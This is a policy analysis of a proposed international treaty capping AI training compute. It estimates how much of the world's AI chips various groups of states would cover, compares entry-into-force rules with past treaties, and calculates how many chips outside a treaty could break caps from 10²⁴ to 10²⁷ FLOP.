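- The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only company that makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used to print the most advanced chips.
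- South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.
- Japanese companies supply essential materials and equipment, including the light-sensitive coatings for lithography.

*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) separates the country where a company has its headquarters from the country where production takes place, and cautions that neither connection is enough on its own to establish government control. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one position, but production in Vietnam accounts for four. TSMC has both its headquarters and its main factories in Taiwan, which makes Taiwan's position unusually strong.

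Of the countries discussed so far, only the United States and China could plausibly train a frontier model on domestic chips alone. The Gulf states, Malaysia, India and the European countries would need imported chips. The Oxford study found in 2025 that the United States and China were the only countries with AI accelerators from domestic companies, and that American companies supplied more than 95% of the world's accelerators.

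Even the United States depends on Taiwan to make and package most of the AI chips it designs. China's Huawei depends less on Taiwan but makes far fewer chips, and it still needs foreign memory. Epoch AI estimates that without that memory, Huawei could be producing only around 1% as much AI compute as Nvidia by 2028.

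## What share would each plausible group of treaty parties cover?

No state has joined a treaty that caps AI training, and no public negotiations on one have begun. How much compute such a treaty would cover depends mainly on whether the United States joined. According to Epoch AI's customs data, any group that included the United States would cover at least 72% of the world's AI compute, and any other group at most about 28%.

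### What governments have done by December 2026

The US government has relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees, the Associated Press reported. The accord is not legally enforceable and does not limit how much compute companies may use for training. Google, Meta and xAI owned about 39% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, which owned another 35%, did not sign.

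At a summit in Washington in September, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November. The details of the channel are still vague. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks what would count as an incident and who would sit at each end.

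Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), but no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Chinese state media reported that Xi also called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Before the trip, Bessent had said that the two sides would advance their new dialogue in Shenzhen (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*), but it is unclear whether officials held a separate session of that dialogue there. The two presidents were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami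 in December (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

These talks are a long way from producing a cap. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump said at the APEC summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

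The American position could change. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) expects them to put AI regulation near the top of their agenda from January. One Democratic representative, Yassamin Ansari, has called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence. But the president negotiates treaties, and the Senate can approve them only by a two-thirds vote. On this evidence, no group of states is likely to adopt a training cap while Trump is president. The groups compared here are possibilities that people have proposed or that follow from where the chips are.

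### Adding up the shares

By location, the United States has 72% of the compute supplied since 2022, China about 10% and all other countries about 18%. The ranges in the table allow for changes over time, from 69% in the United States and 7–14% in China at the end of 2025 to about 74% in the United States a year later.

Six American companies owned 74% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Chinese buyers owned just over 5%. The remaining 21% includes smaller American companies such as CoreWeave, so 74% is a minimum for the United States. If those smaller companies owned another 5% of the world's compute, the American total would be 79%, and American companies would own about 2.1 million H100e abroad. That would be nearly half of the compute outside the United States and China, so a much higher American total is hard to believe. If smuggled chips are counted, China would own about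 9% using Epoch AI's median estimate and 14% using its highest.

The split of other countries' compute between American allies and everyone else is much less certain. The European Union may have up to half of that compute. The table assumes that the allies (mainly the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia) hold half, and its ranges allow for a third to two thirds.

| Parties | By location | By ownership | Input that moves the result most |
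|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China | 72 + 10 = 82% (76–84%) | 74 + 5 = 79% (79–88%) | Chips smuggled into China |
| United States and allies, without China | 72 + 9 = 81% (75–85%) | 74 + 10 = 84% (78–90%) | The allies' share of other countries' compute |
| China and all others except the United States | 10 + 18 = 28% (15–31%) | 5 + 21 = 26% (10–26%) | Whether American allies join |
| Middle powers, without the United States or China | 18% (5–24%) | 21% (4–21%) | How many of them join |
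| Nearly all states | 100 − 4 = 96% (96–99%) | Slightly higher | Whether Southeast Asia joins |

For the groups without the United States, each sum is the most the group could cover, and the low end of each range is what it would cover if many countries stayed out.

The last row uses Southeast Asia as its example of a region that stays out. Chinese companies rent compute there equal to about 2% of the expected world total at the end of 2026. If Chinese customers use half of the region's capacity, as they reportedly do in Malaysia, Southeast Asia has about 4% of the world's AI compute. The high end of the range is for a treaty that lacks only the United Arab Emirates. Coverage would be slightly higher if measured by who owns the chips, because American companies own some of the chips in Southeast Asia and American law could reach them.

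### The United States and China

The most detailed proposal is for a treaty between the United States and China. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the two countries lead the coalition and are the initial members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement. Other states with significant power or influence over AI development could join the council later. The draft keeps the council small so that few governments have to agree to rule changes. It also supports separate American and Chinese verification of compliance, on the assumption that each government will suspect the other of hiding chips.

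Scher and colleagues think a treaty between only the United States and China would be insufficient. They estimate that without global enforcement it would hold for perhaps a couple of years before a developer elsewhere caught up. They expect the two countries to use their influence to bring in nearly all other states, offering security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure and imposing economic sanctions on those that resist. Only parties could own or operate AI chips that might contribute to superintelligence, and they would deny such chips to everyone else.

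The United States already has some of the tools for this, including the November 2026 rule that requires licenses for chip shipments to Malaysia and four other countries. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), the Commerce Department may also respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, a lower export control status or temporary bans on exports to particular foreign companies. A similar rule could make a holdout's chip supply depend on its compliance with a cap. But such rules depend on enforcement, and ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* says it is uncertain whether the department will enforce the November rule.

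The two governments could also use company law to reach chips abroad. American-owned chips abroad were about 5% of the world total at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies get about a fifth of their compute from foreign data centers. It estimates that about 1.2 million H100e of this rented compute is suitable for training the most advanced models, or 2–3% of the expected world total at the end of 2026. If American companies owned none of these rented chips, territorial and company law together would reach about 90% of the world's compute.

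The number of smuggled chips affects this group's coverage more than any other input. A chip smuggled from Malaysia to China moves from outside the treaty to inside it, so more smuggling means higher coverage, but only if China declares the chips. Chinese officials might reasonably fear that a register of chips exported in violation of American law would help American prosecutors. Negotiators could offer an amnesty for chips declared before a certain date.

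Many critics object that a cap mostly binds the side with the most chips. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's, while the customs data give a ratio of about 7. The higher figure is close to the ratio by ownership, which excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent. At either ratio, the same limit on both countries would constrain the United States more, because American developers have many more chips that they could otherwise use for larger training runs. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI."

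The objection is strongest if chips are valuable mainly for training ever larger models. A training cap would remove the American advantage in training scale, but American companies could still use their chips to run existing models. The United States could therefore still serve far more users, or run far more copies of a model, than China could.

China's objection would be that a cap taking effect now would leave existing American models ahead and make it harder for Chinese developers to close the gap with larger training runs. 80,000 Hours reports that China's best models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. Which side gives up more depends on what each government expects to happen without a treaty. If American leaders think their lead will grow, they will see a cap as a large sacrifice. But their confidence may also make them more willing to negotiate.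 Chan thinks Trump's belief in the American lead gives him more leeway to approve talks with China.

### The United States and its allies

A treaty among the United States and its allies would cover about as much compute as one between the United States and China (81% against 82%, with ranges that overlap almost completely), but the two differ mainly in who holds the rest. A treaty between the United States and China would have left out about 5.8 million H100e in mid-2026, spread over dozens of countries that nearly all depend on American chips. A treaty among the United States and its allies would have left out a similar amount, but more than half of it would have been in China, the only country outside it that could plausibly train a leading model on domestic chips.

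The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, has proposed a coalition of the United States and its allies to build AI infrastructure. The plan is not meant to limit training, so it is evidence that such a group could cooperate on AI but not that its members would accept a cap. Members who joined to get more chips and data centers might well see a cap as contrary to their reason for joining.

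The case for an allied cap is that its parties could use the supply chain to restrict what China buys. They would include Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, along with the American companies that design most AI chips. China would find it hard to replace those supplies, and Epoch AI estimates that it is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in the semiconductor supply chain as the United States. An 80,000 Hours article supports this strategy indirectly. Many American officials say the United States cannot slow down because China will not, but according to the article, China has kept up only with American help. If so, the allies could slow China's progress without its consent.

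An allied cap would restrict the parties' own developers from the first day. Allied controls on supply would make it harder for China to buy more chips, but would do little about the 3 to 5 million H100e that it will probably have within its borders at the end of 2026. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. American voters and companies would probably accept an allied cap only if they saw it as a step toward an agreement with China.

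### Groups without the United States

If every country except the United States joined, the treaty would cover about 28% of the world's AI compute, counted by where it is located. That would require American allies such as Japan, Britain and Germany to join a treaty with China that the United States had refused. If those allies also stayed out, China and the remaining countries would cover about 19%.

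China could still have reasons to lead such a group. Xi has called for cooperation on AI safety while Trump rejects global regulation, and a treaty would let China set terms that the United States would later have to accept or renegotiate. Other countries might join in the hope that a future American government would follow. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 is a partial precedent, since it took effect without the United States. But each country that cuts its emissions lowers the total somewhat, whatever the others do, while a cap on training would fail if American developers trained a forbidden model on their own.

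A treaty among middle powers would cover at most 18% of the world's AI compute by location. Middle powers are influential states other than the United States and China, such as France, Japan, India and the Emirates. Some of the compute they host belongs to American companies. A host government could apply the cap to those companies' data centers, but the companies could then do their large training runs in the United States, so the treaty's main effect might be to move the forbidden work there.

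These countries have more influence over the manufacture of chips than over their use. If Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan refused to supply any country that broke a cap, they could affect American developers as well as Chinese ones. It is hard to imagine them threatening this at present, because Taiwan, Japan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defense, and the American companies that design the chips are TSMC's most important AI customers.

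Many governments may not have considered this kind of influence. Liu and Turobov compared 117 policy documents with countries' positions in 137 parts of the AI supply chain. They found that official strategies concentrate on investment and on visible products, such as language models, and tend to omit materials, design services, packaging and networking hardware.

### Nearly all states

The argument for near-universal membership is that a single dangerous model could come from anywhere. Scher and colleagues say that a halt must extend to all countries and compare their goal with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties. They also point out that the treaty failed to keep nuclear weapons from India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined, and from North Korea, which joined but left before acquiring them.

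Even if every country joined, the treaty would not cover all AI compute. Smuggled chips were about 3% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, on Epoch AI's median estimate, and their owners have already hidden them from one set of regulators. If only Southeast Asia stayed out, the treaty would cover about 96% of compute, but the 4% outside it would be 1.6 to 2.1 million H100e at the end of 2026, more than the 1.5 million at Colossus 2.

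Critics of this approach can fairly reply that waiting for every country to join means waiting indefinitely. Scher and colleagues avoid the problem by starting with the two largest powers and adding countries over time. The rules for entry into force, which set how many states must join before the treaty binds any of them, are therefore an important part of the design.

### Should a treaty wait until enough compute has joined?

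States often hesitate to accept limits before their competitors do. A treaty can address this by taking effect only when enough others have ratified it (formally accepted its obligations). Environmental and arms control treaties have defined "enough" in several ways.

| Treaty | Condition for entry into force | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances (1987) | 11 ratifications, representing two-thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986 | In force from January 1989 |
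| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | All 44 states named in an annex | Not in force |
| Kyoto Protocol (1997) | 55 parties, including industrialized states with 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990 | In force from February 2005 |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | 55 parties with 55% of world greenhouse gas emissions | In force from November 2016 |

Kyoto's requirement that ratifying countries account for at least 55% of the industrialized countries' 1990 emissions nearly stopped the treaty. The United States produced 36% of those emissions, and Russia 17%. After the United States rejected the protocol in 2001, the remaining industrialized countries accounted for 64%, or about 47% without Russia. Russia therefore had a veto, and the treaty took effect only after it ratified in late 2004. The test-ban treaty gave each of 44 states a veto from the start. The United States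 and China have signed it but not ratified it.

The AI proposals focus more on which states lead than on what share must join. The draft by Scher and colleagues gives two named states a special role and aims for the widest possible membership. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (2024), an international treaty on AI and human rights that does not limit training, requires five ratifications to enter into force, at least three from Council of Europe members, and has no condition based on compute. Five small countries with almost none of the world's AI chips could satisfy such a rule.

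A training cap could follow the approach of environmental treaties and take effect once its parties had a certain share of the world's AI compute. The next table applies four possible thresholds to the central estimates by location.

| Parties | 55% | Two-thirds | 80% | 91% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China (82%) | Yes | Yes | Too close to call | No |
| United States and allies (81%) | Yes | Yes | Too close to call | No |
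| China and all others except the United States (28%) | No | No | No | No |
| Middle powers (18%) | No | No | No | No |
| Nearly all states (96%) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The thresholds in the climate and ozone treaties, 55% and two-thirds, would not work for AI because the United States alone has about 72% of the compute. It could meet either threshold without any other large country, and the treaty would then bind American developers but not Chinese ones, which is the outcome American critics fear most. Emissions and ozone-depleting chemicals were less concentrated, so the same thresholds could be met only if several large states joined.

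If the treaty took effect only once its parties covered 80% of the world's AI compute, whether either group met the threshold would depend on errors in the data. The range is 76–84% for the United States and China and 75–85% for the United States and its allies. Governments could disagree about whether the treaty was in force because they had different estimates of how many chips smugglers had taken to China. Counting compute by owner instead of location would raise the allied group's share by 3 percentage points and lower the share of the United States and China by the same amount, before any allowance for smuggled chips.

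For the treaty to be unable to take effect without China, its threshold would have to be above 90% of the world's compute, because all other countries together have 90% by location. By ownership, the threshold would have to be about 95%. With a threshold of 91%, any group of states with more than 9% of the world's compute could block the treaty, and the European Union might be large enough to do so alone. This would repeat the problem with the Kyoto Protocol, which could not take effect without Russia once the United States had refused to ratify it, but more countries would be able to block this treaty.

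Naming the essential states is simpler. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required ratification by the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 other states, and it took effect in 1970, two years after it opened for signature. An AI treaty could require ratification by the United States, China, and other states that together have half of the compute outside those two countries. On current estimates, the parties would then have about 91% of the world's AI compute. The United States and China would each have a veto, as in the test-ban treaty, but this would matter little because neither is likely to accept a strict cap without the other. Requiring half of the remaining compute would prevent the two from being bound while countries with most of that compute stayed out, and no single middle power could block the treaty unless it had more than half of it.

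Any condition based on compute would also need an agreed set of national figures. The climate treaties used published lists of each country's share of emissions, which settled in advance how much each ratification would count. AI compute changes much faster. The chips in existence at the end of 2025 will be only 38–51% of those in existence at the end of 2026, so a list based on 2025 would be badly out of date within a year. Negotiators could update the list every six months, but governments would then have a reason to dispute each new estimate. Negotiators could instead fix the list on the day the treaty opens for signature and accept that it will become less accurate.

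Chips would continue to spread while governments waited for the last ratification. Scher and colleagues propose a staged approach that begins with transparency and confidence-building measures and adds restrictions later. Under this approach, each state could register its chips as soon as it ratifies, and the cap could take effect once the United States, China and enough other states have joined. Negotiators would then have better data for the compute condition, and each side would have some evidence about the other's chips before either had to limit its training.

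## How much uncovered compute is enough to break a training cap?

About 330 H100e running for 100 days could break a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Breaking a cap of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the same time would take about 165,000 H100e, less than 1% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Whether the compute outside a treaty could break a cap therefore depends on how many chips there are and whether one developer can use them together, which are hard to infer from the share of the world's compute that the treaty covers.

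### The formula

The number of chips that a training run needs is the size of the run divided by the work that one chip can do in the time available:

chips needed = cap in FLOP ÷ (chip speed × utilization × running time in seconds)

Chip speed is the peak rate, about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second for an H100. Utilization is the fraction of that peak that a training run achieves, assumed here to be 35%. Scher and colleagues use 50% with 8-bit numbers, and call those values realistic but optimistic. A 100-day run lasts 8.64 million seconds.

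One H100e then delivers 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 8,640,000, or about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP therefore takes about 330 chips, and reaching a cap ten times higher takes ten times as many.

| Cap (FLOP) | H100e needed for 100 days | Price of the chips | Share of 20 million H100e (end of 2025) | Share of 32 million H100e (mid-2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 330 | $10 million | 0.0017% | 0.0010% |
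| 10²⁵ | 3,300 | $100 million | 0.017% | 0.010% |
| 10²⁶ | 33,000 | $1 billion | 0.17% | 0.10% |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 165,000 | $5 billion | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| 10²⁷ | 330,000 | $10 billion | 1.7% | 1.0% |

The prices assume that each H100 costs $31,000, as in 2025, and leave out buildings, power and networking. The world totals are based on Epoch AI's estimates. The table includes a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP because Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about that much to train its Grok 4 model, in the largest training run of known size.

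The formula covers only the final training run. Developers also use chips for experiments beforehand, so a holdout that had to work out its own methods would need more compute than the table shows. A collection of poorly connected chips would also fall well short of 35%.

### What changes the result

| Assumptions | H100e to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | H100e to reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit numbers, 35% utilization, 100 days | 330 | 165,000 |
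| The same, but 30 days | 1,100 | 551,000 |
| The same, but one year | 91 | 45,000 |
| The same, but 8-bit numbers | 165 | 83,000 |
| The same, but 50% utilization | 230 | 116,000 |
| The same, but 20% utilization | 580 | 289,000 |
| 8-bit numbers, 50% utilization, one year | 32 | 16,000 |

A year-long training run needs only about a quarter as many chips as a 100-day run that uses the same total compute. Such a long run is unattractive in a competitive market because rivals may release better models before it ends. A treaty would weaken that pressure by holding the leading developers to the cap, so a holdout could take a year to exceed it.

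The effect of the number format depends partly on how a treaty counts operations. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a run counts as the number of operations performed or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. A billion 8-bit operations count as a billion, and a billion 32-bit operations count as two billion, so developers gain no extra allowance by using shorter numbers. But an H100 does 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so it would reach the cap in half the time. Epoch AI understands that major AI laboratories now widely use 8-bit formats for training, so this case is realistic. If a treaty counted only 16-bit equivalents, a developer could do 2 × 10²⁴ operations in 8-bit numbers without breaking a cap of 10²⁴.

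Utilization depends on the software and the network as well as the chips. A developer with unfamiliar hardware might get 20% instead of 35%, and would then need 75% more chips.

Together, these choices can change the number of chips needed for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP from 16,000 to more than 500,000, a factor of about 35. The caps in published proposals differ by a factor of 1,000, so negotiators' choice of cap would affect the number of chips needed more than any of the technical assumptions.

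### Why 99% coverage can be too little

A treaty that covered 99% of 20 million H100e would leave 200,000 outside. A developer that could use all of them together could finish a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 83 days. If the chips were instead spread evenly over 200 sites that could not work together, each site would have 1,000 H100e and would need 45 years to finish the same run.

Spreading the chips out protects a high cap much better than a low one. Each of those 200 sites could break a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 33 days.

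A treaty can cover a larger share of compute and still be weaker. Suppose one treaty covers 90% of the world's compute and leaves out 2 million H100e, split into 20,000 separate clusters of 100. None of those clusters could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, although each could barely do so in a year. Another treaty covers 99.99% and leaves out only 2,000 H100e, all in one data center. That data center could break the cap in 17 days.

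A treaty would have to cover about 99.2% of 20 million H100e to prevent a single developer with all the remaining chips from reaching a cap of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a 100-day run. The required share rises to 99.83% for a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP and 99.998% for a cap of 10²⁴. The plausible groups of parties fall well short of this. A treaty between the United States and China would have left out about 5.8 million H100e in mid-2026, enough for 35 simultaneous runs of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Even a treaty that every region except Southeast Asia joined would leave out enough for 10 to 13 such runs at the end of 2026. Those groups would have to rely on the chips outside being scattered, controlled by companies the parties can regulate, or dependent on the parties for replacements.

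Covering a fixed percentage of the world's compute also becomes less protective as the total grows. One percent of the stock was 200,000 H100e at the end of 2025 and will be roughly 390,000 to 520,000 a year later, while the number of chips needed to break the cap stays the same.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), written for the Existential Risk Observatory, reaches a similar conclusion from a different starting point, the principle that any capacity sufficient to violate an agreement must be under control. On this view, a treaty needs a list of every sufficiently large cluster, and an average level of coverage cannot replace that list.

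Large clusters have become much more common. According to Epoch AI, the largest data center in the world had 100,000 H100e in September 2024, and would have needed 165 days for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The record reached 200,000 in February 2025, when xAI expanded Colossus 1 in Memphis. Since late November 2026, each of the five largest sites has had more than four times the 165,000 H100e needed to finish such a run in 100 days. Koopmanschap and Barten write that training methods requiring less communication between chips are making it easier to split one run across sites. As those methods improve, a treaty gets less protection from uncovered chips being spread out.

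### Horinger and Stargate UAE

Two data centers outside the United States are single-site examples of the formula. Huawei's Horinger has about 81,000 H100e, and the first phase of Stargate UAE could hold 160,000 to 240,000.

| Cap (FLOP) | Time for Horinger | Time for the first phase of Stargate UAE |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 10 hours | 3–5 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 4 days | 1–2 days |
| 10²⁶ | 41 days | 14–21 days |
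| 5 × 10²⁶ | 204 days | 69–103 days |
| 10²⁷ | 408 days | 138–207 days |

Horinger has only about 0.25% of the world's compute, yet it could break a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP in under a week. A treaty that China did not join would therefore fail at that level, however much compute it covered elsewhere. Breaking a cap of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take Horinger nearly seven months, and a developer trying to finish sooner would want two sites of that size.

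The training time depends on whether Huawei can use the whole campus for one job. The chips are in two zones, and Epoch AI's construction timeline implies about 19,000 H100e in one building, 22,000 in another and 40,000 in the largest. The largest building alone would need 83 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP and more than a year to reach 5 × 10²⁶. Huawei's 910C fell short of its rated speed in tests, which suggests that all these times may be about a third too short. Training in 8-bit numbers could shorten them. Epoch AI estimates the site's capacity at 1.6 × 10²⁰ 8-bit operations a second, and if Huawei's chips and software could train a model well at that precision, the whole site could reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about 100 days.

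Stargate UAE's first phase is close to the size needed for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. The full gigawatt would support 800,000 to 1.2 million H100e and could finish the run in two to three weeks. These figures assume the buildings are full of chips as efficient as those in Colossus 2. The 87,500 H100e that the United States approved for G42 in late 2025 would need about 190 days for the same run.

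Stargate UAE would be a much greater threat to a cap that the United States had not accepted, because American companies are due to operate the site. Only China could regulate Horinger, because it is in China, belongs to a Chinese company and is filled with Chinese chips.

### Where proposals put the cap

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four specify a training cap: the draft by Scher and colleagues, *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues (2025), and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025). The other four deal mainly with verification and don't specify one.

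| Proposal | Ban on training above | H100e needed for 100 days | License or monitoring above | Limits on the size of a cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 330 | 10²² FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100e |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,300 | None given | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 330,000 | 10²⁵ FLOP | License above about 100 H100e, ban above about 10,000 |
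| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 330,000 | 10²⁵ FLOP | License above about 1,000 H100e, ban above about 100,000 |

The last two proposals state their cluster limits in FLOP per second, which the table converts to H100e at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each. These limits can matter more than the cap on total FLOP. At 35% utilization, a cluster at the upper limit in *A Narrow Path* would need about nine years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP and could do only about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. Aguirre's upper limit is ten times higher and would allow 10²⁷ FLOP in about 11 months.

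National laws have mostly used higher thresholds, but for a different purpose. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, describes President Biden's 2023 executive order and a Californian bill, SB 1047, which both set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and California's governor vetoed the bill. Both measures used the threshold to trigger duties such as reporting to the government, not to ban models, so a regulator could tolerate some harmless models above it and some dangerous ones below it. Errors matter more with a cap, because a limit that is too high permits a dangerous run and one that is too low forbids a useful one.

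### MIRI's reasons for a low cap

The draft by Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has the lowest cap of the four, at 10²⁴ FLOP. Several models near the frontier in 2025 used more than that. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, DeepSeek-R1 about 4 × 10²⁴ and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models above the cap by mid-2025.

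Their main argument is that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and that setting the cap too high would do far more harm than setting it too low. They would prefer to limit what models can do, but say that nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they use FLOP as a substitute that inspectors can measure.

Scher and colleagues also expect better algorithms to get more out of a 10²⁴ FLOP training run by the time a treaty takes effect, so they want the cap set some margin below the level that is dangerous today. They want governments to act before anyone trains a dangerous model, because once one exists, a treaty would have to control who runs it as well as who trains new ones, and that would require much more intrusive inspections.

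Arms control has a precedent for setting a limit below what states already have. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the United States and other naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. But an AI model whose weights are public can't be scrapped the way a ship can, because anyone can go on copying it. The draft deals with existing models through a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training (further training of a finished model). A cluster of about 33 H100e could reach that limit in 100 days.

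Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would remain legal under supervision. A developer would report its code, data and expected FLOP in advance, and could use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. *Article IV*, a version of the same clause on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is more lenient. Under that version, a run counts as approved after 30 days without a reply from the treaty's agency, unless the agency asks for more time.

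Scher and colleagues chose a threshold of 10²² FLOP because a run of that size takes about a week on 16 H100s, so hobbyists would not cross it by accident. They add that models of this size have so far appeared harmless. Monitoring runs above the threshold would also let the agency see whether forbidden research was improving algorithms.

The third number in the draft, 16 H100e, is the size of the largest cluster that may operate without monitoring. On the draft's assumptions, such a cluster would need two years to reach the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. At 35% utilization with 16-bit numbers, it would need almost six. But it could easily reach 10²² FLOP, so supervising medium-sized runs would depend partly on small owners obeying the law. The draft also limits an unmonitored cluster's total memory to that of 16 H100s, 1,280 gigabytes, to make it harder to divide a forbidden run among many small sites.

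The limit of 16 H100e is a compromise. A lower limit would burden more individuals and universities and leave inspectors more small clusters to find. A higher limit would shorten the time needed to break the cap, and a cluster of 100 H100e could do it in about a year. Scher and colleagues say the limit may have to fall to 8, which would double the time a single cluster at the limit needs to break the cap. They describe all their numbers as best guesses. The draft lets the head of the treaty's technical body change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both agree to keep it.

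### The case for a higher cap

A higher cap would affect far fewer people. Pistillo and colleagues argue that compute thresholds let regulators target the most powerful systems without burdening small companies, universities and individual researchers. That depends on the threshold being high. The chips for a 100-day run of 10²⁴ FLOP cost about $10 million, which many companies and some universities can afford. The chips for a 10²⁶ FLOP run of the same length cost about $1 billion, which few organizations could afford.

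Pistillo and colleagues also call training compute an imprecise measure of harm, and they recommend using a threshold to trigger closer examination instead of as an end in itself. An outright ban at 10²⁴ FLOP would prohibit many models that closer examination would clear. Scher and colleagues partly answer this objection by allowing supervised exemptions for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety research, but every exemption would need approval, and the United States and China could each veto it.

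Enforcement is also easier with a higher cap. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work into monitoring known chips, tracking new ones and finding undeclared ones. They expect the first two tasks to remain feasible as the forbidden amount of compute shrinks, because inspectors can monitor individual chips and only a few companies make them. Finding undeclared clusters becomes impractical much sooner.

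Governments might also accept a higher cap more readily. A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would be twice the size of the largest known training run, so it would not force any developer to stop current work. But developers could still train models well beyond today's largest, and if one of those models turned out to be dangerous, the treaty would have come too late. Even with a higher cap, other parties would have little warning if a party with large data centers withdrew. Colossus 2, with about 1.5 million H100e, could do 10²⁷ FLOP in a little over three weeks.

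The main disagreement is about how dangerous models trained with 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP will become. Developers have already trained dozens of models above 10²⁴ FLOP, and Scher and colleagues accept that their cap is below the level at which they would expect danger with 2025 algorithms. The case for a low cap therefore depends on algorithms improving. If research continued under a treaty, a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP could become unsafe within a few years. If a treaty also slowed research, as their draft is meant to do, the extra safety margin from a lower cap would be worth less, and it would be harder to justify a limit that as few as 330 chips could break.

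Setting the cap at the wrong level would do less harm if negotiators could revise it. Pistillo and colleagues say any threshold needs a mechanism for updating it. But lowering a cap is harder than raising one, because models trained under the old limit would remain in use and governments would have to restrict developers who had planned around it.

### How the cap compares with errors in the counts

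Estimates of world compute are far too rough to show whether a treaty has left out enough chips to break a cap. Even a 1% error in a stock of 20 million H100e is 200,000 H100e, more than a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP needs. To rule out a 100-day run of 10²⁴ FLOP from the totals alone, researchers would have to count the world's chips to within one part in 60,000.

Suppose that the parties' registers list 19.8 million H100e and the best estimate of the world total is 20 million, so 200,000 appear to be missing. If the world total could be wrong by 5%, the true number could be anywhere from zero to 1.2 million, enough for seven runs of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at once. Some of the difference would also not be hidden chips, because the world total includes retired chips and chips still waiting for installation. If 2% of the stock had been scrapped, 400,000 H100e that no longer existed would appear to be missing.

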